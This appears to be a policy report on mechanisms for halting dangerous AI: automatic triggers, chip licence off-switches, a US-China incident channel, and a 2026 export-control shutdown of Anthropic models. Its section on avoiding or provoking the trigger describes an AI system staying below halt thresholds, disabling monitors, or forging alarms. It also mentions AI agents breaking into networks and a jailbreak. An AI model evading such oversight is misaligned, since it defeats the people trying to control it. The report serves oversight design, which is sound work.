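Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the UN suspended its sanctions on Iran but could restore them through "snapback", a process that a Security Council veto could not block. Crowell & Moring's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran* explains that the sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could therefore guarantee their return by vetoing that vote.

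Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint on 28 August 2025 to restore UN sanctions on Iran (Arms Control Association, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). A resolution to keep the sanctions suspended won four votes on 19 September. A week later Russia and China proposed a delay, which was defeated by nine votes to four with two abstentions (FDD, *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions 'Snapback' Deadline*, 2025). The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (Sinaiee, *UN sanctions on Iran officially reinstated*, 2025). The Council did not have to draft new measures, because the old resolutions and a list of 43 people and 78 organisations came back into force (AKP, *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*).

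Iran then argued that the three European countries had in effect left the deal and so lost the right to make the complaint that triggered the sanctions, bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reports. The drafters of an AI treaty should expect the same challenge and decide in advance who may complain and whether an objection suspends the measure.

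Under an AI version, permission for the largest training projects could lapse after a complaint unless the members voted to renew it. The 30 days allowed time for negotiation, but a treaty could set six hours instead. However, Russia and China had accepted a clause aimed at another country, whereas the United States and China would be letting a rival halt their own companies' projects by filing a complaint. To discourage frivolous complaints, the treaty could also pause the complainant's comparable projects.

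### Why the pandemic bonds paid so late

The World Bank designed its pandemic bonds to send money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. Investors bought them in 2017 and stood to lose their money if a disease met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and there had to be 250 cases, 250 deaths in the countries covered, and at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Laboratories had to have confirmed more than a fifth of the cases, and the total had to be growing exponentially.

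Covid-19 first met the growth test on 31 March 2020. The outside firm that did the calculation needed data from that week and the next, so its report was dated 16 April. On 27 April, more than six weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, a committee divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. The last of the money did not arrive until September.

Strict conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks, but they also ruled out early help. Gulf Times reports that before one earlier calculation, bondholders disagreed about whether the disease was growing fast enough to trigger a payout. Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020) notes that the bonds had also drawn criticism for failing to pay out during the 2018 Ebola epidemic. The same facility had a separate cash fund that a committee could release at its discretion.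 That fund paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks and transferred money within days of approval. In this case, the committee was faster than the automatic rule. An AI trigger that waited for 50 deaths, the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, could also rule out an early response.

### Perimeter and the 1983 false alarm

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper, describes how it probably worked. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would look for the light, radioactivity, shock and pressure of a nuclear explosion, and the system would check whether it had lost contact with the leadership. If both conditions held, a person in a bunker would decide whether to launch, with little other information.

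Accounts differ on how automatic the system was. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), Blair described a small crew carrying out mechanical procedures while machines did the rest. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites Soviet documents showing that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s but never ran the system that way. Podvig's account is probably more reliable because it draws on records that were not public in 1993.

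Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. The journalist Nicholas Thompson argued on KPBS (2009) that Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether a radar warning was real, because the Soviet Union could still retaliate if they were killed. A reliable automatic halt might similarly let governments investigate an AI alarm before doing anything drastic.

Requiring two conditions guards against a fault in one of them, but only if a single event cannot cause both. Barrett points out that a terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow could set off the explosion sensors and cut the communication lines. For an AI trigger, a power failure might both stop a data centre's security reports and disconnect its staff.

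Stanislav Petrov's decision is the best-known case for keeping a person in such a system. On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then several more. Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite command centre, saw that the visual picture did not confirm the launches and reported a false alarm. An account held by the National Security Archive quotes him as reasoning that "they don't start it with only five missiles". About 23 minutes passed before he could be sure. Investigators later found that the software had misread signals in difficult lighting.

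Petrov used knowledge that the programmers had not built into the alarm, which is the main benefit of a human check. However, he was probably not the only safeguard against nuclear war. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) counts at least three levels of command above his, and Podvig thinks they would have recognised the error anyway. On a warning alone, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made a launch possible but did not order one, and then waited for actual explosions. The incident therefore supports a staged response at least as much as relying on one alert officer.

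### How often a trigger would be wrong

Like the transcript monitor in the third section, an automatic trigger would raise mostly false alarms, because the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a test runs daily at 100 data centres and wrongly reports a loss of control once in every 1,000 runs. That produces 0.1 false alarms a day, or one about every ten days. Suppose also that a real loss of control has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at any given site on any given day, and that the test catches 90% of them. Real alarms then occur at a rate of 100 × 0.000001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 a day, so

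probability that an alarm is real = 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.09%

Over 27 years, operators could expect about one real event and 1,000 false alarms.

Whether to act on such an alarm depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that it is real, *C* the cost of a needless halt, *L* the loss from a real event, and *e* the share of that loss a halt would avert. Halting costs *C* if the alarm is false and leaves a loss of (1 − *e*)*L* if it is real. Doing nothing costs *L* if it is real. Halting therefore has the lower expected cost when

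(1 − *p*)*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eL*)

The duty officer's rule in the previous section gives almost the same answer when *C* is small compared with the loss averted. The table applies the fuller rule to three responses, assuming that a real event would cost $1 trillion. All the costs and shares are invented.

| Response | *C* | *e* | Break-even probability | Probability that the alarm is real | Worth doing? |
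|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt after one test | $1 billion | 50% | 0.2% | 0.09% | No |
| Cut the site off from outside networks for six hours after one test | $10 million | 30% | 0.003% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Full halt after a second, independent test agrees | $1 billion | 40% | 0.25% | 45% | Yes |

The second test has the same error rates as the first. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms to about one in 27 years but raises the share of real events missed from 10% to 19%. A staged trigger would isolate the site at once and run the second test during those six hours. Needless isolations would cost about $365 million a year, compared with about $37 billion for a full halt after every alarm.

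The 45% figure assumes that the tests are independent. If one false reading in ten came from a fault that affected both tests, false alarms would occur about every 100 days, and only 0.8% of the alarms that passed both tests would be real. A full halt would still be worthwhile on these figures, but by a much smaller margin. A human reviewer who sees only the data that set off the first test adds little independent protection.

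The answer also depends heavily on *L*, which nobody can estimate well. If *L* is $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the break-even probability for a full halt after one test falls to 0.002%. Following the rule would then mean halting every ten days for decades, and operators would probably learn to ignore the trigger or switch it off. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent an automatic alert order to about thirty Soviet missile command centres. Staff at all but one recognised it as an error and disregarded it. That was fortunate, but operators might also disregard an order to halt a dangerous AI system.

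### Conditions for an AI trigger

Training compute is the easiest condition to write down. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties on that basis. Like the Dow's 250-point threshold, this fixed number becomes outdated as the quantity it measures grows. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months.

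Regulators also depend on developers to report their compute honestly. Cloud companies' records could provide a check, and software has used such records to identify AI training with 95% accuracy. But at that accuracy, checking 100 sites daily would produce about five errors a day. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to hide their training, either. Like the pause order in MIRI's draft treaty, a limit on training would also not cover a system already running.

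Measured research acceleration would give earlier warning but is a poor trigger for a halt. METR took eleven weeks to estimate it at Anthropic, and reasonable analyses gave results both above and below the company's threshold of a doubling. The drafters' choice of benchmarks could therefore determine whether such a rule took effect. Like the pandemic bonds' growth test, it also needs data collected over a period of time. It would be better suited to triggering slow, less disruptive measures, such as admitting inspectors or starting weekly reports to other governments.

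Theft of model weights is more clear-cut, and it already counts as urgent under Gomez and colleagues' escalation criteria. The automatic response should be to warn other governments and cloud companies, which could look for the stolen copy on their machines, because halting the developer's own data centre would not affect that copy.

For loss of control itself, the most promising triggers are specific actions, such as an agent accessing a network without permission. Anthropic's new classifier already blocks some of these actions. Extending this from one company to many would require a common definition of a forbidden action, and sensors that developers could not secretly turn off.

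### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

The most ambitious proposals would build the trigger into the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip containing thousands of small security blocks, each controlling some essential part of its work. Every block would go through the same cycle:

1. It generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to an authority.
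2. The authority signs a licence that works only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of computation.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so restarting the chip does not renew it. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

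The design stops chips by not renewing their licences, because an "off" signal might never reach chips in an unknown place with no internet connection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls expiring licences the only reliable remote off-switch, since the owner can block any message telling a chip to stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international "pause button", notes that licences can be delivered to a disconnected site on a storage device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds a milder option, in which a chip without a licence slows down instead of stopping.

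The length of a licence limits how quickly a halt can take effect. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that an ordinary network failure does not cut off legitimate users. But a chip that renewed a three-day licence just before an alarm could keep running for almost all of that time. Because the allowance is measured in operations, a lightly used chip could run even longer. Licences lasting a few hours would stop chips sooner, but the licensing service would then have to be about as dependable as the electricity supply.

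Governments would also have to agree on who signs. If both the United States and China had to sign every licence, either could stop all the chips by refusing, much as any permanent member could bring back the sanctions on Iran. If either signature were enough, the chips would stop only if both refused, and each country could keep its own companies running. The first rule allows a faster halt but also lets each country damage the other's economy. Anyone who stole the signing keys could unlock the chips, and anyone who destroyed every copy could disable them permanently. Petrie recommends splitting control of the keys among several parties and keeping encrypted backups in widely separated places.

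None of this was ready for use in 2026. Ansari's survey in April found no working prototypes of chips that securely meter their own computation, which these licences require. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Even if work had begun that month, such chips would become widespread only between late 2031 and 2034. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but its makers built them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to access them. Petrie has also proposed a firmware lock for existing chips, which would be quicker to introduce but easier for a skilled attacker to defeat.

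A takeoff in 2027 or 2028 would therefore run mostly on chips without these switches. Petrie's design is also meant mainly to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking chips. A government that openly seized a data centre and had years to work on its chips would be harder to stop. But if the takeoff lasted only weeks, even a lock that a government could eventually break might hold long enough.

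### Avoiding or provoking the trigger

A capable AI system might learn what triggers a halt and stay below that level. To make this harder, some measurements could come from equipment the system cannot reach, such as separate electricity meters, and inspectors could keep some of the conditions secret. A rule that halts a site when reports stop arriving would prevent the system from avoiding a halt by disabling its monitors. Staying below a compute threshold would also leave the system with less compute to use. None of this would help if the system could achieve its aims without doing anything the sensors measure, so people would still need the power to order a halt on other grounds.

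The system could also forge alarms to halt a competitor, just as it could deceive a duty officer into doing so, or provoke so many alarms that operators concluded the trigger was broken. A hostile government could do the same. This is another reason to make the automatic stage brief and reversible, since provoking a six-hour disconnection gains an attacker much less than provoking a month-long shutdown. Operators could treat an unusual run of alarms as evidence of tampering and require people with independent records to approve any change to the trigger. They should also not let the trigger do anything irreversible, such as destroying chips, because a single deception could then cause permanent damage.

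## A direct channel among the states that host the compute

Chips with built-in licences will not be widespread before 2031, so an international pause before then would depend on governments ordering companies to stop. Together, the United States and China could stop most of the world's advanced AI computing. To do so in an emergency, they would need to learn of the danger, believe each other and act at about the same time. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work.

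### Where the compute is

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's dataset, and China hosted about 15%. These proportions are rough, because the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and companies have built a great deal since. They are also based on where the machines are rather than who uses them, and Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department moved in mid-November to restrict that access.

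The supply chain is even more concentrated, but in different places. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips designed by American companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The five governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the two main hosts therefore have leverage over most of the industry.

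The three supplier governments would matter little within a 72-hour window. Refusing to deliver chipmaking machines slows future chip production but does not switch off chips that are already running. These governments could help most beforehand, for example by requiring off-switches in new chips. During the emergency, the governments that matter most are those with running data centres on their territory. Leaving Taiwan out of the channel would also avoid a dispute with China over whether Taiwan could take part as a government.

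### Why two governments might be quicker than fifteen

Suppose each government takes six hours on average to agree to a pause, and one that has not yet answered is always equally likely to do so in the next hour. If the governments answer independently and all of them must agree, the average wait for the last answer among *n* governments is

6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) hours

This gives 9 hours for two governments, 13.7 for five and 19.9 for fifteen. Going from fifteen governments to two saves about 11 hours, which is useful but far less than the 40 hours detection took in the first section's example.

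A smaller group also has fewer members who might refuse. If each government has a 90% chance of agreeing, two governments will both agree 81% of the time, while all five permanent members of the Security Council will agree only 59% of the time.

That comparison overstates the small group's advantage, because its two governments are the ones most likely to disagree over AI. If the United States and China each had a 50% chance of agreeing, both would agree 25% of the time. Adding the other three permanent members, at 90% each, would lower this only to 18%. A two-state channel therefore saves some hours but leaves the hardest disagreement unresolved. Its more reliable advantage is that the governments making the decision can also carry it out.

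### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The following month, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) argued for a direct line because advanced civilian models might pose catastrophic risks that prevention alone would not remove. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Ford, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*).

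The talks then lapsed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump administration to continue them but found it uninterested. Officials said that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model changed this, and the two governments quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel before President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the summit to hold a dialogue on AI.

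In July, Quartz (2026) reported plans for US-China talks in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the talks to begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States went further and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. American officials announced plans for the system before the leaders met in Washington, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*.

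The two governments published their agreement after the summit of 23–25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said the countries had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text is almost identical but refers to "AI incidents", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

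The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if one side mistook an accident for an attack.

The two governments soon described the arrangement differently. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of using the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Officials who had prepared only for people misusing a model might not think to report a model that acted against its developer's wishes.

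Bessent gave the fullest public account of the channel in a speech on 10 November. He said it would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his warning that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

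Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's account of his remarks does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more general agreement on AI safety and says the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

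The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions an "action plan" for stable relations, which the two sides had still to draw up. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. Four meetings in a year are unusual and have probably helped, but they also make the channel depend on two people, and a crisis line has to work even when the leaders dislike each other. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

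### What the governments have left open

The September texts do not define what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the kind of notice each side would give is also unclear. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow specified most of these details.

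| Question | US–China AI channel, from public statements | Washington–Moscow arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on duty? | Not stated | Operators at both ends, day and night |
| What must a government report? | "Serious incidents" involving its own models, in Bessent's description | Listed events, such as certain missile launches and unexplained nuclear incidents |
| In what form? | Not stated | Written messages, with fixed formats for routine notices |
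| What happens next? | Not stated | The state whose weapon is involved must try to make it safe; otherwise the leaders decide |

EconoTimes also describes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing have not settled which incidents call for an alert, or how each should react to one. One side could therefore misread a technical failure as an attack even if the line worked perfectly.

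A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how to draft a notification threshold for events nobody understands yet. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" means a government need not finish its investigation before calling. The agreement also covers signs of interference with missile-warning systems, so a state has to report some things it merely observes.

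Bessent's description is narrower. A duty to report incidents involving one's own models would cover an American model that broke into a Chinese network, if the American government knew about it. It would not clearly apply if China found an unidentified AI agent in one of its power companies. An AI version of the 1971 wording could require a call about any unexplained AI activity that might harm the other country, whoever made the model.

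*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) examines a later model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. The centres exchange arms-control treaty notices around the clock. Al-Sayed sees merit in short, formatted messages, partly because writing the formats makes governments think through technical and organisational problems beforehand.

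But those centres report on weapons that governments own. Private companies hold most of the information about advanced AI, and Al-Sayed points out that the public learned of some of the 2026 break-ins only because companies reported them. Even with a perfect line to Beijing, the American government could have had nothing to send in the nine days before OpenAI discovered its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Requiring companies to report incidents would probably speed up a warning more than the line itself. Al-Sayed goes a little too far, though, in concluding that such a channel is pointless without regulation of the companies, since the victim's government could still use it to ask questions.

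### Hotlines that worked and calls that went unanswered

Washington and Moscow created their hotline because of delays during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later Moscow broadcast his final offer on public radio to save time. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August. It carried teleprinter text rather than speech. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk that a hurried interpreter would make a mistake. Operators tested the line every hour.

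Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, later recalled that the line ended at the Pentagon, so somebody had to connect it to the White House when the first Soviet message came in. The two sides sent about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. The United States launched aircraft towards the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why. His message removed a likely cause of misunderstanding within hours. A government would need to send a similar message if one of its AI systems got into a rival's network by accident.

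A hotline can carry threats as quickly as explanations, and this one did not make the two governments decide anything together. On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting, and Johnson sent American warships closer to Syria.

American calls to China have sometimes gone unanswered. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. American officials tried for hours to reach Chinese counterparts who would speak to them, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The two defence ministries agreed on a dedicated telephone link in 2008. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin. China said the United States had not created a suitable atmosphere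 for talking.

In both cases, the obstacle was political, and better equipment would not have removed it. Analysts often suggest that Chinese officers cannot discuss a crisis before their leaders have settled on a position, and that Beijing thinks reliable hotlines encourage American forces to take risks near its coast. The second concern applies less to AI, because neither country would gain from a runaway system. The first could delay a reply by many hours. One remedy would be to let duty staff acknowledge an alert and exchange agreed technical details without approval from their superiors. They would not need to apologise, accept blame or say what their government intended to do.

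Such a line might also have been useful in spring 2026. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an American analyst used a language model to produce a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept it.

### How central banks acted together within days

Central banks have done more than notify one another. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and banks around the world found it hard to borrow dollars. Three days later the US Federal Reserve expanded its swap lines by $180 billion and opened new ones with the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada. Under a swap line, the Federal Reserve gives another central bank dollars in exchange for its currency, and the two later reverse the exchange at the same rate. The foreign central bank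 lends the dollars to its own commercial banks and bears the loss if one of them fails to repay.

On 8 October, 23 days after Lehman's failure, six central banks cut interest rates at the same time, most of them by half a percentage point. They had no joint council, so each bank decided under its own rules. The Federal Reserve's committee approved its cut on a conference call the day before. China's central bank also cut rates that day but did not join the announcement. A government that does not want to appear to take instructions from a rival can still act on the same timetable.

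The central banks were faster in March 2020 because six of them had made their swap lines permanent in 2013. When Covid-19 caused another shortage of dollars, these six announced cheaper and longer loans through those lines on Sunday 15 March, four days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The new terms applied that week. On 19 March the Federal Reserve added temporary lines with nine more central banks.

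An AI equivalent would be two national pause orders, drafted in advance and timed to take effect together. Washington would order American companies to stop and Beijing would order Chinese ones, so neither government would have to obey the other or a shared official. The channel would carry the alert, the evidence and a proposed start time for the pause. This looks more achievable than the joint duty officer in the fifth section's sample mandate, although it would do less to bind a reluctant government.

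The comparison with central banks is too favorable to governments in two respects. Central bankers already had the legal power to act and had met regularly for years, whereas American and Chinese AI officials have hardly begun to meet. Interest rates are also public, but if China announced that its companies had stopped training, American officials would want proof, and a developer days from superintelligence could gain a great deal by cheating. Even with these advantages, the central banks took days to act rather than hours.

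### How much time a channel would save

In the first section's example, the response took 90 hours, including 4 for notification, and the window was 72 hours. A perfect hotline would cut notification to almost nothing, but the response would still take 86 hours. If the two governments also used the line to compare records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, they might halve the 24 hours of confirmation, bringing the total to 74. They would then have to decide in under 8 hours instead of 10 for the response to fit the window.

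An alert is most useful when it lets others start work early. If the United States warned China as soon as a developer noticed something odd, Chinese companies could search for copies and isolate vulnerable systems while American engineers were still investigating. This overlap could save much more than 4 hours. But such early alerts would be uncertain, and governments will be reluctant to send them if each one is embarrassing or ends up in the newspapers.

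Agreeing to decide together could even slow a response. If Washington could stop a model at once but had promised to consult Beijing first, keeping the promise would delay the shutdown by hours. A sensible rule would let the host state act immediately and tell the other while doing so. Waiting to consult makes sense only when the measure needs both states, such as a pause of all comparable projects.

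### Mistrust, excluded states and copies elsewhere

The most serious objection to relying on the channel is that the two countries mistrust each other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that both are investing heavily because AI could greatly amplify a state's power. A state that sends an alert tells its rival that a powerful system exists and that its developer has trouble controlling it. The rival could use this to steal the model or to speed up its own work while the other side paused. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* adds that verification is much harder than with missiles, because inspectors can count warheads but cannot easily establish everything an algorithm can do.

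These problems affect some messages more than others. A government that reports a failure by one of its own companies is admitting something embarrassing, so the other side has some reason to believe it. It might still invent a failure to make its rival pause, but a request for help in finding copies would be hard to misuse like this. An assurance that everything is under control is easy to send, so the other side should give it little credence unless records support it. An accusation against the other country is the least likely to get a useful reply. The channel could therefore start with admissions and technical warnings. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution quoted by EconoTimes, similarly suggests beginning with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

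Other countries will object to two governments deciding between themselves how to handle a danger to everyone. The Medicare breach affected Australia, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have informed its government. Both hosts might also want to keep an incident quiet to protect their industries. As a partial answer, the two governments could keep the decisions to themselves but promise to pass any alert about escaped weights or an uncontrolled model to other affected states within an hour. Forwarding an alert would not delay the decision, and the excluded states could begin defending their networks.

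The channel would be weakest against copies in third countries. If the rest of the world had a million advanced chips and one copy of an AI system needed 100, there would be room for 10,000 copies even after the United States and China had shut down all their own data centres. American cloud companies operate many of the data centres abroad, so Washington could reach some of them through those companies. For the others, the two governments would need a current list of operators and of officials who could order a disconnection at night. They would also have to share enough technical detail to identify a copy, and anyone with that detail might learn how to hide one.

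## How fast one government can stop a model at home

A government doesn't need other countries' agreement to stop a model running on its own territory. The closest thing to a real test was on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Less than five hours later, customers everywhere had lost access to both models.

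The two products share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work and released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with much stronger safeguards. American officials feared that people could get around those safeguards ("jailbreak" the model) and use it for cyberattacks. Nobody had lost control of either product, so the case is good evidence of how fast a government can withdraw a product but a poor guide to stopping an AI system that resists.

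### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

| Step | Washington time | Time since Amazon's call |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon warns the Treasury Secretary | Thursday 11 June, about 6 p.m. | 0 |
| Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | 1 p.m., 12 June | 19 hours |
| Commerce Department's letter arrives | 5:21 p.m., 12 June | 23 hours |
| Customers lose access | about 10 p.m., 12 June | 28 hours |
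| Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again | 26 June | 15 days |
| Commerce lifts the controls | 30 June | 19 days |
| Public access to Fable 5 returns | 1 July | 20 days |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives most of the times for the first two days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the letter arrived, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the later dates. Axios puts Amazon's call on Thursday night but doesn't give the hour, so 6 p.m. is an assumption.

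The warning reached the government almost by accident, and an emergency plan cannot depend on that kind of luck. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned that his researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had already told the company.

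Officials tried persuasion before they used the law. They spoke to Anthropic for hours early on Friday and then set the 90-minute deadline, but the company kept the models online. The two sides disagree about why. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had cited a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic withdrew the models only after it received the letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties. If Commerce had sent the letter at 1 p.m., customers might have lost access before 6.

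The decision took longer than 28 hours, because officials had already chosen export controls before Amazon's call gave them an occasion to act. The White House had first threatened Anthropic with the controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

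In the first section's example, detection took 40 hours. Adding 28 hours gives 68, just inside the 72-hour window. But the American government saved a lot of time by confirming very little.

### How much officials had confirmed

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim is easy to check because most of those models were on sale to the public. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

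The jailbreak alone therefore looks like a weak reason for a worldwide withdrawal. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the suspected Chinese access was also part of the motive. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Either concern might have justified a pause even if the jailbreak was minor, but the government did not publish its evidence for them.

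Reversing the order took far longer than imposing it. Commerce had set no expiry date, and talks in Washington reached an impasse within days. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Meanwhile, defenders abroad went without the model. *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) describes the setback for South Korean agencies and companies that had just joined Anthropic's cybersecurity programme.

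The shutdown lasted more than 18 days, over 70 times as long as the six-hour isolation in the staged trigger described earlier. If the harm from a halt grows in proportion to its length, an alarm must be roughly 70 times as likely to be real to justify the longer halt as to justify the shorter one. A government that wants to act on weak evidence should therefore set the halt to expire early.

### An export rule used as an off-switch

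The government used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters are fast because Commerce can send one without first writing a public rule.

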